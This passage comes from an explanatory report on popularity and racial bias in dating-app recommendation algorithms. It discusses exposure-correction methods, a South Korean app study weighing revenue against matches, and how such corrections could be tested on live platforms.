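| Simulated users | 0.299 → 0.307 | 50% → 76% | 0.708 → 0.535 |
| Academic co-authors | 0.459 → 0.475 | 42% → 45% | 0.688 → 0.686 |
| Network of trusted reviewers | 0.468 → 0.472 | 43% → 45% | 0.695 → 0.679 |

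Inequality here is the Gini coefficient, where 0 means that everyone appears equally often. Accuracy improved slightly in all three cases. The gains in exposure were large only with simulated users, where the researchers had put the display bias into the data themselves, and were small on real networks. A list of co-authors does not record who was recommended to whom, so the researchers had to infer visibility from features such as the number of past interactions. A dating company has logs of every profile it displayed and could estimate visibility much better. None of the three data sets came from a dating app, and none of the tests examined race.

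The method also corrects only for what people saw, not for what they like, so a strict popularity ranking on the imaginary app would still leave out every B profile. A minimum-exposure rule would complement the method by making the app show pairs it would otherwise never display.

### Popularity and profit on a South Korean app

Whether a company would adopt any of these corrections depends on what they cost. The most detailed evidence comes from *Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms*, by Musa Eren Çeldir, Soo-Haeng Cho and Elina Hwang. Çeldir gives a full account of the study in *Essays on Contemporary Matching and Allocation Problems* (2023). The data cover 15 months on a major South Korean app with 198,857 men and 39,939 women. The app recommended two people to each user every day. A user could open a profile, then pay to send a message, which the recipient could accept or ignore.

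Users also rated one another's attractiveness from 1 to 5. A person whose average rating was one point higher appeared in 64 per cent more recommendations, after adjustment for gender, age, region, religion, smoking, time on the platform and whether the app had verified the person's name. The regression did not adjust for how often people used the app, so part of the difference may come from the app favouring active users who were also popular.

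To explain why a company might want this bias, the researchers built a model in which the app chooses what share of the women it shows to men are popular. A man pays to write to a woman if:

chance that she accepts × her value to him ≥ value of his other options + price of the message

Popular women are worth more to the average man but are also choosier, and every woman becomes choosier as her messages pile up. Let q be a popular woman's extra appeal and α the strength of the link between that appeal and her choosiness, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An app that earns money from messages then does best by favouring popular women whenever:

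α < 2 ÷ (2q + 1)

If q is below 0.5, the right-hand side is greater than 1, so the condition always holds. If q is 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.71, and popular women whose choosiness exceeds 0.71 discourage so many men that the app earns more by favouring other women. Crowded inboxes weaken the bias, whichever group it favours. An app that maximises matches has a further reason to favour popular women less, because an unanswered message brings in revenue but no match.

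The researchers then trained a program on the real data to predict who would open, write and accept, and simulated three ways of choosing recommendations. These are the results per 1,000 recommendations, calculated from the totals:

| | To maximise revenue | To maximise matches | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Women shown to men** | | | |
| Share who are popular | 69% | 52% | 45% |
| Messages | 140 | 113 | 61 |
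| Matches | 20 | 28 | 9 |
| **Men shown to women** | | | |
| Share who are popular | 68% | 66% | 43% |
| Messages | 25 | 24 | 9 |
| Matches | 11.2 | 11.4 | 4.1 |

For the women shown to men, maximising matches conflicted with maximising revenue. Ranking for matches rather than revenue brought popular women's share of recommendations much closer to their share of the membership and produced 38 per cent more matches, but 19 per cent fewer paid messages. For the men shown to women, the two goals hardly conflicted, because popular men were not much choosier than other men. Both goals heavily favoured popular men.

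Random recommendations did badly on every measure, with 59 per cent fewer matches than under revenue maximisation and 67 per cent fewer than under match maximisation. Çeldir calls them "unbiased" and concludes that a certain degree of bias against unpopular users can benefit both the company and its customers. But random recommendations also ignore the app's data on who suits whom, so fairness alone does not explain these losses. On the imaginary app with own-group preference, personal ranking exposed all profiles equally, as random display did, but produced 11 per cent more matches. A fairer rule that still used people's individual tastes would probably have hurt the Korean app's results much less, but the study did not simulate one.

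The simulation probably also overstates how well the two goal-driven methods work. The same predictions determined both the recommendations and the simulated users' responses, so whenever the program overrated a pair, recommending them improved its results more than it should have.

How much a company gains from bias may change as it grows. In an extension of the model, an app that makes more matches attracts more new members later. The faster the app can grow, the closer its best policy for revenue is to the one that maximises matches. Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the research, *Popularity Matters More than Compatibility on Dating Apps* (2023), concludes that bias may be low on a young platform and increase as the platform matures and focuses on revenue. This is a prediction from the model, as the researchers did not follow any app through those stages.

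### More exposure or more rejections?

The main objection to all of these corrections is that exposure is not what users want. If many viewers do not like a group's profiles, showing those profiles more often may mostly produce more rejections.

The Korean data suggest that this worry is partly mistaken, because a match also depends on whether the person shown accepts the message. Popular women accepted 7.8 per cent of the messages they received, while other women accepted 13 per cent. In the simulation, men sent fewer messages when the app showed them fewer popular women, but the higher acceptance rate still led to more matches.

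Something similar may hold for race. On OkCupid in 2009, Black women replied about a quarter more often than women in general. If men liked a Black woman's profile 72 per cent as often as the average profile, as with the B profiles above, and she was 25 per cent more likely to respond, her profile would produce 90 per cent as many matches as the average profile each time it was shown (0.72 × 1.25). The reply rates are old and the 72 per cent is invented, but a gap in likes can exaggerate the gap in matches.

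The objection is stronger when an app gives profiles extra showings without regard to taste. In the random simulation on the Korean app, less popular people had their full share of exposure, yet matches collapsed. Most of those showings went to viewers who had little interest in the person shown. Skips from badly chosen viewers can also lower a profile's later ranking. A company with a minimum-exposure rule should therefore choose viewers by their individual match probability where possible, and check that minority users aren't being shown only to one another.

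None of this evidence shows how extra exposure would affect a racial minority on a real app. The Korean study sorted people by average rating, and an unpopular user there may have little in common with someone viewers pass over because of race.

### Stored records and live apps

None of these studies changed what people saw on a working dating app. Zhao and colleagues, Tomita, and Tomita and Yokoyama ran their methods on stored or synthetic data. Çeldir and colleagues simulated users from stored data, and Kawamura and colleagues did not use dating data at all. Breeze uses related rules, such as its guarantee to show a user to everyone that user likes, but it has published no figures on how they affect exposure or matches. Meta's correction for housing ads shows that a large company can adjust a ranking by estimated race in a live system, though an ad, unlike a match, needs only one side's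 interest.

Stored data are a poor guide to how much these corrections reduce accuracy, and may overstate the loss. In Zhao and colleagues' test, a recommendation counted as a success only if the user had already given that person the top rating. Someone the user had never come across counted as a mistake, even if the user would have liked them. A list that resembles the old lists will therefore look more accurate than one that introduces overlooked people, so part of the 4 per cent loss that re-weighting seemed to cause in one recommender may not be real.

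A platform can learn how viewers respond to people they have never seen only by showing them those people. Kawamura and colleagues suggest that platforms use a small percentage of their traffic to show profiles at random, limited to plausible pairs, such as people within a reasonable distance of each other. A company could use the responses to estimate what a correction would do before launching it.

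A full trial is harder to design on a dating app than in a shop, because users compete for places in one another's lists. If the app gave extra exposure to half of its overlooked users, some of that exposure would be taken from the other half, so comparing the two halves would exaggerate the benefit. The company would do better to introduce the correction in some cities and not in others, then count matches for each racial group in both sets of cities after the algorithm has retrained several times.
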